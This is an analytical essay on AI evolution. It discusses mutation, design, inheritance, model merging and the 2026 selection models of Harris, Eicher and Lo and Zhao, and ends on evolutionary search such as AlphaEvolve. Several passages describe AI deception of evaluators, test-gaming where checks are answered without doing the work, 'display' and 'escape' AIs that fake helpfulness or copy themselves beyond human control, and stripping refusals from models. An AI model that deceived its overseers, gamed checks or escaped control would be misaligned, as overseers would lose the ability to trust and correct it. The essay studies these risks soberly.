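Mutations are undirected, meaning that a mutation's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to occur. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, and chance eliminates most helpful ones while only a few individuals carry them. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives a standard estimate that a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of taking over a population, and he puts the time it needs to spread at 768 generations. An AI developer who finds a 3% improvement, by contrast, can put it into every new copy at once.

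Planned changes can also be much larger. Harris expects that when AI systems design their own successors, some will have little in common with their parents after one generation. He also treats design as a one-way process, whereas a DNA letter that mutates can mutate back. Large changes do occur in nature, and Boudry and Friederich mention that a single mutation can give an animal an extra limb. But large random changes rarely help, while engineers can often predict what a large change will do, as aircraft designers do with the laws of aerodynamics.

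This foresight leaves less for selection to explain. One can measure how much foresight and selection each contribute in bits, or yes-or-no choices. Picking the best of eight variants supplies three bits, since three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. Yudkowsky points out that a complex feature of a corporation may take hundreds of bits to specify. People supply nearly all of them by design, and selection through bankruptcy adds only a handful. If AI is similar, its complex traits will mostly reflect what designers were trying to build, which counts against Hendrycks's comparison with wild animals. But a handful of bits is enough to pick a harmful variant that already exists. For example, if one of eight candidate assistants flatters its users and outsells the rest, three bits of selection will make flattery the norm.

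Designers also cause changes they did not plan. Training a model to write better code alters billions of parameters and may change how the model treats people. Unlike the improvement in coding, such side effects are undirected, and customers may select for them without the developer's knowledge. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects AI variants to arise from copying errors or from design. This matters because his argument requires variation in selfishness, which at present is more likely to come from side effects, imitation of people and deliberate choices than from copying errors.

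### Can a neural network evolve in small steps?

Before he wrote about AI services, Drexler had asked why natural selection could never produce some machines that engineers can. His paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems* (1989) compared organisms with machines built from molecular parts. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* quotes a summary that he wrote about twenty years later, which makes the following argument:

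1. A system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates, and occasionally benefits from, significant changes that nobody has coordinated.
2. It has to keep working, and stay competitive, after every one of these changes.
3. Organisms meet this condition, and it affects how they are organised and how they grow.
4. Engineered systems generally do not meet it, and they don't need to, because a designer can change many parts together.

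Suppose an engineer wants to replace a machine's quarter-inch pipes with half-inch ones. The fittings, valves and supports must change too, and a machine with only some of the new parts will not work. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* uses this example in a reply to Drexler. Mutations happen in the genome, not the finished body, so a machine could have a compressed genome in which a single change enlarges every part, without the need for ten separate lucky mutations.

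Neural networks, the mathematical functions behind modern AI models, are engineered, but their parameters behave more like Drexler's organisms than his machines because they tolerate small changes. Gradient descent works because a tiny change in the parameters usually causes only a tiny change in the loss. Developers also save memory by rounding parameters to fewer digits, often with little reduction in quality. However, randomly nudging every parameter of a trained model will usually make it worse, so training programs calculate the direction in which to move each one.

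The code around a model is more fragile, since one wrong character can stop a program. But the design of a network fits the Foresight Institute's reply well. A developer can give a network 60 layers instead of 40 by changing one number in a settings file, and training will then find new parameters that make all the layers work together, as growth coordinates the parts of an embryo.

Drexler's condition is therefore a weak reason to think that neural networks cannot evolve gradually. He was right, however, that design can take routes that natural selection cannot, since intermediate designs can be "fertile as concepts" even if they would not work well as physical systems. A research team can spend months on a new architecture that does worse than the old one until the last component is added. Natural selection would probably have eliminated such an architecture at the first step.

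### Inheritance of acquired improvements

Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life, is rare in animals but easy in AI. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles the blacksmith built up at work, whereas a copy of a model includes every adjustment that earlier training made to its parameters. Agents can also pass on notes, tools and instructions. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while running. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research contrasts inheriting acquired traits with waiting for useful random mutations, and quotes Steels, one of Müller's co-authors, as calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

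Acquired improvements can raise a population's average without any selection. Suppose 100 identical agents each complete 60% of their tasks, then learn enough on the job to complete 65%. Their owner then copies each agent once, so the next generation starts at 65%. Because every agent left one successor, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the whole gain is in the second term. Selection can add to this gain. If one agent had reached 70% and the owner had copied only that one, every agent in the next generation would have started at 70%.

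Bad lessons spread just as easily as good ones. If an agent discovers that nobody checks the last pages of a long report, its copies begin with that knowledge, whereas each young animal would have to discover such a trick for itself or learn it from others. Owners can slow down this Lamarckian evolution by copying an agent as it was on its first day, but they then discard everything it has learned since, including what was useful. An ordinary chatbot doesn't change its parameters during a conversation, so what it picks up is lost unless other software saves it.

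*Instrumental succession* (2026) extends the Lamarckian comparison to pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The model learns the words and phrases that people use often because they are common in the text. The paper also compares pre-training, more loosely, to the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a useful behaviour survive better, and selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn, until it is almost an instinct. The Lamarckian comparison seems closer, because pre-training puts learned behaviour directly into a model without selection among models. In both comparisons, the model inherits from people rather than from an earlier AI. But when one model's writing ends up in the text used to train others, its habits can pass to models that do not descend from it.

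### Horizontal transfer

Bacteria constantly pass traits between lineages, a process called horizontal transfer. A bacterium can take up a whole gene for antibiotic resistance that evolved in a quite different species. *Hurdles to horizontal gene transfer* reports that in some bacteria such transfers happen more often than mutations of single DNA letters.

AI developers have several ways of doing the same. Other teams can adopt an improvement as soon as its inventors publish a paper or release their code. Developers can also share adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. They can even merge two models into one. For example, if a parameter is 1.2 in a version of a model trained for coding and 0.9 in a version of the same model trained for translation, a simple merge sets it to the average, 1.05. Doing this for every parameter can produce a model with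 some of both skills, without repeating the training.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues compare such borrowing to gene transfer in bacteria and to cancers that reuse growth programs already in the body's genome. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a further step in their argument, in which a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and add it to itself. A lineage could then install a finished part instead of evolving one.

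Borrowed parts do not always fit. *Plug-and-play evolution of the Klebsiella pneumoniae capsule locus enables serotype exchange* notes that a new gene may clash with the host's existing genes and reduce the host's fitness, and that such gains are thought to succeed only rarely. AI has similar barriers. Averaging the parameters of models works best when the models were adjusted from the same original. In two networks trained separately from random starting points, parameters in matching positions usually do different jobs, so their average is meaningless. An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained for. Ideas and methods spread more widely, but using them requires training a model.

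Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing of this kind tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction", which is true of whole models but not of their parts. Suppose companies A and B have ten models each, and A discovers a training method that doubles the number of successors a model leaves. If B cannot copy the method, A's share of all models rises from 50% to 67% in one generation and to 80% in two. If B adopts the method immediately, each company's share stays at 50%, but every new model is made with the method. Sharing therefore cancels selection between the two lineages and makes the method spread faster. Antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria in much the same way, and selection still acts on the resistance genes.

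A part that can move between products can outlast the product in which it first appeared, even if the part is harmful. For example, if a popular adapter makes models faster but also makes them ignore some safety instructions, withdrawing one of those models leaves the adapter in all the others.

Corrections can spread horizontally too, if developers know where to send them. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing adapters and merged models as if they were genetic material. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools and merges. With these records, a developer who discovered a dangerous adapter could trace every product that contains it. But people who trade modified models anonymously have little reason to keep such records.

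### Learning from failed variants

According to *The Resource Frame*, failed organisms contribute nothing to later generations, whereas failed intermediate states in AI training still provide information about which way to change the model. An animal that dies young does affect evolution, because its genes become slightly rarer. But its death leaves no record of what went wrong, so the next mutation is no more likely to avoid the same problem.

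The difference in speed can be large. Suppose a machine's dial has 1,024 settings, only one of which works. If a failed test shows only that the setting was wrong, trying them one by one takes about 512 tests on average. If each failure also shows whether the setting was too high or too low, halving the remaining range each time takes about ten. Gradient descent gets even more information from each attempt, because it calculates a direction for every parameter at once.

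Developers can also learn from failure in this way outside training. If a model deceives its testers, developers can delete it and still use the record of its behavior to change how they train the next one. A dog breeder who stops breeding from a dog that bites removes some genes but may never learn why it bit. Learning from failure lets people correct faults faster than selection in the wild does. However, companies keep many of their results private, so several may make the same mistake, and they can't learn from faults that no test has revealed.

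### Generation time and population size

Selection needs many generations to have a large total effect, and the length of a generation depends heavily on the part of the AI system. Developers may need months to train a leading model, hours to train an adapter and seconds to rewrite a prompt. Rapid evolution is therefore most likely in prompts, memories and small adjustments to models, and people who watch only new model releases could miss it.

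A large population produces more variants and makes luck less important. As a rough rule in biology, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than one divided by the number of competing individuals. An advantage of 0.1% is easily large enough to matter among a million bacteria, but among 20 AI models it would have to exceed about 5%. Having more users doesn't enlarge the population, because a billion conversations with one model all use the same parameters. But if a company has 100,000 agents that keep separate memories, it has 100,000 slightly different variants.

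Small populations weaken blind selection more than they weaken breeding. If a developer tests two models on 10,000 questions each, chance will typically shift the difference between their scores by about 0.7 percentage points or less, so a real difference of 3 points will be clear. The developer can keep the better model even with only two to choose from. In a market with 20 models, an equally small difference in quality could easily matter less than advertising or a lucky launch date.

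Evolution also requires turnover. Yudkowsky argues that limited resources alone do not keep selection going, because a substantial part of the population also has to die and be replaced. In his example, tiny self-copying machines have consumed the whole Earth and have nothing left to build from, so they might not complete even one more generation before the Sun dies. AI currently has plenty of turnover, since companies retire old models and use the computers for new ones.

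### Corporations, nanodevices and neural networks

Yudkowsky was replying to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their traits, and had compared getting rid of it to getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that there will be some selection pressure, not how much. To build complex adaptations, selection needs accurate inheritance, substantial variation that affects reproduction, and frequent births, all sustained over many generations.

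Corporations fail this test because they copy themselves badly. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and it cannot copy them when it creates a new firm. If half of a company's distinctive traits survive each time, only about 6% remain after four generations, which leaves selection almost nothing to build on. DNA, by contrast, can preserve a useful gene for millions of generations. Rainey's imagined business would overcome this obstacle because its routines are stored in an AI system that its owners copy to each new branch.

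Nanodevices, machines of molecular size, might not evolve because their copies could vary too little. Engineers could encrypt the building instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble them completely, and every working copy would be identical. An assembly fault might still pass from one machine to the next, but Yudkowsky expects the effect on reproduction to be tiny. In his example, a faulty device copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in 100 million.

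| | Bacteria | Corporations | Encrypted nanodevices | Models adjusted from earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate copying | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variation that successors inherit | Yes | Yes, but it soon fades | Almost none | Yes |
| Number of generations | Enormous | Few | Few before materials run out | Few for large models, potentially many for prompts and adapters |

Neural networks avoid both problems. Developers can copy them as exactly as nanodevices could be copied, and any adjustment passes to the next copy in full. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporations apply better to models trained from scratch, which inherit methods and data from their predecessors but no parameters. His point about the number of generations still applies to large models.

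A version of the encryption idea could work for AI. Rana and Singh recommend "signed and revocable agent variants". A developer's computers would run only agents with a valid digital signature, and would reject any that someone had altered without permission. This would block unauthorised variation on those computers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can run it on software that does not check signatures.

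One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can do serious damage without building anything complex. Suppose self-copying machines have a circuit that makes them stop after a while, and in one machine the circuit is broken. Its descendants will soon outnumber the others, even though they have lost a part and evolved no new ability. The objection is especially relevant to AI, because training has already supplied the complex abilities. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model may leave most of its skills intact, and if users prefer that version, it can become the most widely copied one in a single generation.

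## What do mathematical models of AI evolution predict?

Hendrycks made his case without a mathematical model, although he could have adapted many from evolutionary biology and economics. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a model if the future of the world was at stake. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and said he could not see how the paper supported such an extreme conclusion.

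Cowen wanted any model to reflect, among other things, that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they were already doing by preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since most people do not look for ruthless employees.

The other was that people can offer AIs contracts. Employers face what economists call a principal-agent problem when they (the principals) cannot watch everything a worker (the agent) does, so they tie the worker's pay to results. If AIs don't mind risk, Cowen wrote, people may get the best possible work out of them this way. If AIs dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat. If they do no work at all, people may stop investing in them, so they will leave fewer successors.

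Three papers published in 2026 now offer models. All three include some version of the first feature, and one comes close to the second.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI programs that design their own successors while people decide which successors get to run. The process works as follows:

1. It starts with a single program.
2. Each program m proposes successors. The probability that it proposes program n is Qₙₘ.
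3. People decide how much computing power to give to each program's successors. This amount is the program's fitness, fₘ.
4. The successors propose successors of their own, and no earlier program ever reappears.

If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum covers every program m. The result is a family tree that branches forever. Harris makes the tree infinite because the number of possible programs is practically unlimited. If a program has to fit into one terabyte of memory, there are still more than 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possibilities, though nearly all of them would crash.

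People control the fitness function, so the programs are domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's terms, even though people don't control the designs and no longer supply any of the variation.

The number of successors a program leaves can be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose design A leaves three successors, but each of those successors, and each later descendant, leaves only one. Design B leaves two, and so does each of its descendants.

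| Generation | A's descendants | B's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 |

A is ahead after one generation, but B's line overtakes it in the second, by 4 to 3. Harris measures this long-run success with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a line multiplies in each generation. If Zₙ(s) is the number of descendants that program n has after s generations, the exponent is the value that Zₙ(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. B's exponent is 2, and A's is 1 because its one good generation matters less and less as time passes. A developer who compared the two designs only by their immediate success would choose A, even though B's line does better in the long run.

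The exponent can fall along a line of descent but cannot rise, because everything that descends from a program's successor also descends from the program itself. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has fitness 1, its successors have fitness 1.5 or 0.5, and each later change is half as large as the one before. After a first step up, fitness can approach 2. After a first step down, it can never exceed 1, so that whole branch's share of the population shrinks towards zero. The example depends on the changes getting smaller, but it shows how one early design choice could limit everything built on it.

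### When does fitness rise?

Selection raises average fitness if successors are exactly like their parents, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. Suppose three equally common programs leave 1, 2 and 3 successors, for an average of 2. If successors inherit their parents' fitness, the next generation's average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3)/6, or about 2.33. But differences between parents and successors can outweigh this gain, as the Price equation shows.

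In Harris's model, programs do not necessarily design good successors. In the simplest counterexample, there is a single line of programs, and each designs one successor that is worse than itself. With no other line to take over, fitness can fall to zero. An intelligent program might design a worse successor by mistake, or because a worse design is sometimes a necessary step towards a better one.

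Harris therefore looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. The weaker condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the maximum reachable fitness. If η is 0.2 and the maximum is 10, the population will at least double each generation on average in the long run. But average fitness may still rise and fall indefinitely.

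The stronger condition, **η-locking**, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. Harris proves that if η-locking holds and reachable fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches that limit.

With the same numbers, the locked programs with fitness above 9 outgrow all the other programs combined. Among the others, a program with fitness of 9 or less multiplies by at most 9. An unlocked program with fitness 10 leaves ten successors, but at least two of them are locked copies with fitness 10, so it adds at most eight to the others. The others therefore grow at most ninefold per generation, while locked copies of a program with fitness 9.5 grow 9.5-fold. Over 100 generations, those copies gain on the others by a factor of more than 200. The same reasoning works for a threshold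 of 9.9 or 9.99, so eventually almost every program is a locked copy with nearly the maximum fitness.

Developers could easily meet part of this condition by storing a model's parameters and continuing to run it unchanged. Ensuring that the copy's fitness never falls would be harder. For example, a spam filter that is never updated would lose fitness as soon as spammers changed their methods.

The upper limit on fitness matters too. Without one, a new program might be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors made up nearly the whole next generation. If 70% of those successors were useless, about 70% of the population would be useless, however many good copies had accumulated before. Even with a limit, convergence means only that the share of unfit programs shrinks towards zero. If one program in a million is still bad enough to cause a catastrophe, a population of ten million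 contains about ten such programs.

### Why selection might favour deception

High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the programs that benefit them. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Assuming η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, he proves that both parts approach their maximum.

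Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of up to 6 points for capability and up to 4 for deception. Only a program with the most of both can reach the maximum of 10. An entirely honest program can reach only 6, even if it is as capable as any other. If this program and the best deceptive one copied themselves faithfully, at rates proportional to their fitness, the deceptive program's line would be about 165 times as large after ten generations.

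Harris's proof doesn't settle the dispute between Boudry, who expects laboratories to select against deception, and Müller and colleagues, because it assumes that deception is advantageous. Under a different rule, the result could be different. If people gave nothing to any program they caught deceiving them, the deceptive program would receive 10 when it wasn't caught and 0 when it was. It would then do better on average than the honest one only if its chance of being caught was below 40%. The result also depends on deceptiveness being independent of ability at real work. If the most deceptive designs were always poor at real work, selection would favour whichever combination had the highest total, and that might include little deception.

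Harris's remedy is to take human judgement out of the decision. If computing power went to programs according to their performance on a well-defined computational task, a program would gain nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. He accepts that programs might still score well without doing what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, but this would not specifically promote deceiving people.

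The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because programs can also cheat on objective tests. Suppose developers rank programs by how many of 100 automatic checks their software passes. One program writes software that passes 90 by working properly. Another writes software that works properly on only 80, but it recognises the other 20 checks and returns the expected answers without doing the work, as evolved programs have often done. It scores 100 and gets more computing power. It has not tried to fool any person, but its owners are as wrong about what it can do as if it had. Objective criteria also exist only for some tasks. Developers can count correct proofs automatically, for example, but they have no such test for whether an answer to someone thinking of leaving a marriage is wise.

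Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied how much a better test would help. In his simulations, each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an effect on the model's test score and a separate true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive. About 35% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive when score and value were unrelated, and none were when the two matched perfectly. In another set of runs, 10% of the available beliefs came from a group designed to be deceptive, but about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, including some from the other groups.

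No single improvement worked well in Eicher's simulations. When evaluators became better at recognising harmful beliefs, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' scores fell too. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when done alone. Combining both measures with mutation, which kept introducing new beliefs, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and left scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so two of the three might be enough. Because his models responded only to a score, the results apply to automatic tests as much as to human judges.

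### How much faster is directed evolution?

Two papers from November 2026 by the financial economist Andrew Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao build on a model that Lo published with Brennan in 2011. In the Brennan–Lo model, each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds. For example, birds might nest on a hill, where they breed only in wet years, or in a valley, where they breed only in dry ones. If 60% of years are wet, birds that always choose the hill have the most offspring on average, but their line dies out in the first dry year. In the line that grows fastest in the long run, 60% of the birds nest on the hill and 40% in the valley. Long-run success depends on growth compounded over many generations, as with the lineage exponent.

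*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses this model to compare the speed of three kinds of evolution after the environment changes. It measures how badly adapted a population is by its **growth regret**, the long-run growth it loses by not behaving in the best way. If p is the probability that an action will succeed and f is the share of individuals that choose it, growth regret is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

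The regret is zero when f equals p. In the main example, the probability changes from 40% to 60%, but nearly every individual still behaves as if it were 40%. Their regret is about 0.081, so they grow about 8% more slowly per generation than they could. One individual in 10,000 already behaves as if the probability were 60%. The table gives the average number of generations needed to remove 99% of the population's regret.

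| Kind of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The rare, well-adapted line outgrows the others | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other individuals also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, they also try out a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here because the right behaviour is rare. With an advantage of 8% per generation, the well-adapted line needs about 114 generations just to become as numerous as the rest. If nobody started with the right behaviour, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Learning removes this delay. Trying more variants also helps, but with diminishing returns. Five variants per generation reduce the time to 4.1 generations, and twenty reduce it only to about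 3.7.

Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning closes enough of the gap in each generation, which in this example means more than about 7.8%. If learning closes only 1%, the population needs 223 generations, which is more than Darwinian evolution takes.

The ranking also assumes that every lesson and every variant improves behaviour, and that only the size of the improvement is uncertain. Real agents often learn the wrong lesson, and most changes to a working program make it worse. The comparison also measures time in generations rather than months, and a generation in which an agent builds and tests twenty variants one after another may take much longer than one without testing.

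The paper's analysis of mistaken targets tests Harris's remedy more formally. Suppose the best behaviour is 60% but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 50%. The agents approach 50% as fast as they would have approached 60%, and their measured performance keeps improving, but their true regret stops falling at about 0.02. An objective criterion therefore helps only to the extent that it measures the right thing.

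In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the line with the right behaviour still has more offspring. But its advantage is now only 2% per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need roughly 450 generations to become as common as the other line, or more than 110 years if each generation took three months. Even this slow correction happens only if real success determines how many offspring each program has. If a laboratory used the same mistaken test to choose which programs to copy, selection would not correct the mistake.

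### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AIs that benefit people. Each AI in their model either uses part of its resources to serve people, which they call aligned behaviour, or uses all of them to copy itself. The term describes only behaviour, so an AI can be aligned without caring about anyone.

Helping people in general does not help an AI spread. If an AI makes people healthier and richer, they can afford more computers, but its selfish rivals may use those computers too. Aligned behaviour can spread only if people favour the specific AIs that help them.

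Lo and Zhao's main idea is that this could happen after a disaster. Copies of the same AI share parameters and infrastructure, so a failure can hit all of them at once, and people then choose which ones to restore. If they mostly restore helpful AIs, being helpful works like insurance: it costs something in normal times and pays out when the whole line is in danger. With no rewards in normal times, the share of aligned behaviour that gives a line the fastest long-run growth is

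f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

- p is the probability of a disaster in each AI generation.
- c is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping.
- s is people's accuracy. They restore a helpful AI with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The formula applies when s is above one half.
- a/h is how well AIs can restore themselves (a) compared with how well people can restore them (h).

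The best share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and 100% if it gives more than 1. The next table shows the results for a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping.

| People's accuracy | Aligned share if AIs cannot restore themselves | Aligned share if they can do so 10% as well as people can |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

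In this model, once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection does not favour any aligned behaviour, even if people never make mistakes. Hendrycks argued that very capable AIs would have little to gain from cooperating with people. The model makes this argument more precise, because AIs may still gain a great deal from people but have no reason to help if they would gain nearly as much without helping.

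Rewards in normal times can do much more. If people add a bonus B to the resources of AIs they judge to be helpful, selection favours fully aligned behaviour whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a 10% cost (c = 0.1), a bonus of 12.5% is enough. This bonus is the closest any of the three models comes to Cowen's contracts, although the AIs do not decide how hard to work.

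### How the incentive could disappear

AI systems' incentive to help people may not last. An AI line can put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it using fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favouring self-restoration. Growth in the AI population can also weaken the incentive, because each AI receives less human help after a disaster. If the population can grow without human help, aligned behaviour eventually disappears.

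People may also stop making the effort to reward the right AIs. In the model, checking AIs carefully takes effort, while everyone may share the benefits, so careful people have fewer children and die out. This is the least convincing part, because people do not inherit the habit of evaluating software, and a government can pay evaluators out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex.

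Even if some aligned behaviour survives, it may be too little. Suppose one unit of aligned activity helps people twice as much as one unit of selfish activity harms them. At least a third of AI activity must then be aligned for AI to benefit people overall. With only 20% aligned, as in the example above, the human population would eventually shrink as AIs became more numerous.

In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the outcome depended on luck. Two runs had identical settings, but one had five disasters in the first human generation and the other had only one. The five disasters slowed AI growth enough for people to become numerous and restore more AIs, which strengthened the AIs' incentive to help people. In the other run, AIs multiplied too fast and the human population declined towards zero. Over 1,000 runs, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52% of the time. AIs that could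 not restore themselves at all never drove people to extinction in the model, because they depended on human help to survive disasters.

### Penalties that are too strong

People can also punish selfish AIs directly by limiting how many copies they leave. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such penalties. Selfish AIs carry on as before, while compliant AIs spend 10% of their resources on helping people. Display AIs remain selfish but spend 15% on looking helpful. Escape AIs spend 20% on copying themselves where people have no control. People misjudge selfish and compliant AIs 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without this spending or any penalties.

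| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness has the advantage below that range. Above it, looking helpful works better than being helpful, because compliant AIs are punished heavily whenever people misjudge them. If people made mistakes only 5% of the time, however, compliance would beat both display and escape at any penalty. The danger in this example comes from combining harsh penalties with poor tests, so improving the tests would be safer than reducing the penalties.

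AI populations that stay aligned under human control may not stay aligned after it ends. If people then no longer distinguish helpful AIs from selfish ones, and helping lowers an AI's reproductive success by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its initial value over 50 AI generations. The change can be much slower if people still reward helpfulness to some extent. In three other simulated cases, with 50 AI generations to each human one, an average of at least 87% of behaviour was still aligned during the first human generation after control ended, but this eventually fell to between 20% and 48%. A population could therefore look safe for decades while selection slowly made it less safe.

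Training can also undo good behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper, considers an agent that has learned to follow a rule among people and then trains in an environment that rewards only finishing the task. The agent can lose the rule, but this takes more training if it learned the rule more thoroughly.

Lo and Zhao's insurance argument also depends on copies of an AI acting independently, so that some help people while others do not. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. If they all did the same thing in each generation, the lineage could not spread its risk. With a 2% chance of disaster, a 10% penalty for helping and 95% accuracy, its best strategy would then change from helping 14.6% of the time to never helping.

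### What the models leave out

None of the models uses measurements of real AI systems. Lo and Zhao say that quantities such as the accuracy of human judgement and AIs' ability to restore themselves are hard to estimate, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Harris shows what would follow from η-locking but does not estimate how likely a real program is to meet the condition.

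The models also leave out much of how AI development works. In Harris's tree, two lines cannot merge or share code, although developers constantly borrow from one another. In Lo and Zhao's models, lines compete but do not exchange parts. All three models follow whole programs or AI copies, so they cannot show what happens when developers keep one module and discard the rest. The AIs in these models also do not plan ahead, form alliances or try to influence the people who judge them, although an AI that understood the fitness function might try to change it.

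These models leave out competition among companies, which is their most important omission for Hendrycks's argument. He claims that this competition will push people to copy AIs they would otherwise reject. Harris treats the fitness function as something people choose, and Lo and Zhao treat human rewards in much the same way, apart from the cost of checking. No company in any of these models loses customers because it withdrew a profitable but deceptive AI.

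## What do engineers get when they evolve AI components on purpose?

Engineers have been running evolution inside computers since the 1960s, so they can measure its results instead of relying on mathematical models. They write a program that makes variants of something, scores them and copies the better ones. Such methods often beat deliberate design on problems with too many combinations to check, and Boudry sums up their record with a rule from the chemist Leslie Orgel: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." However, they sometimes produce variants that score well in ways the engineers never wanted.

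### How an evolutionary search works

For decades, the main difficulty was that random changes to a program usually break it. Language models have eased this problem because they have read a great deal of code and can propose changes that make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a 2023 system, Evolution through Large Models, that used them in place of random mutation. A typical search now works as follows:

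1. An archive stores earlier variants and their scores. At first it may contain only one variant, usually a simple one that a person wrote.
2. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers but often giving weaker ones a chance.
3. A language model reads the parent's code and writes a changed version.
4. An evaluator, which is another piece of code, runs the new version and scores it.
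5. The program either adds the new version to the archive or discards it, then returns to step 2.

The archive lets a search get past temporary setbacks. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to run. Reorganising its data slows it to 12 seconds, but allows a further change that cuts the time to 4. A search that builds only on the fastest version so far would discard the reorganised program and never reach the 4-second one. An archive can keep the reorganised program so that the search can build on it later.

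This is directed evolution, like Arnold's work on enzymes, except that the mutations are no longer blind.

### Programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google's AI laboratory announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A user gives it a description of the problem and a simple first attempt. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically also provides the evaluator, which the paper calls the "fitness function". Two of Google's Gemini language models write the variants. The faster one tries many ideas, and the more powerful one makes fewer but better suggestions.

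According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the database, but the ranking also preserves variety. One method groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program can be kept even if a long one scores higher.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Another evolved program made an operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it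 in 20%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had helped a neural network for planning power flows in electricity grids find workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

People set the score in all these cases, but getting it right can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Suppose a mathematician wants a function that is positive everywhere, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. The search may find a function that dips below zero between two of those points and scores better than any valid answer. The mathematician then has to add a condition and start again.

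### An agent's own code

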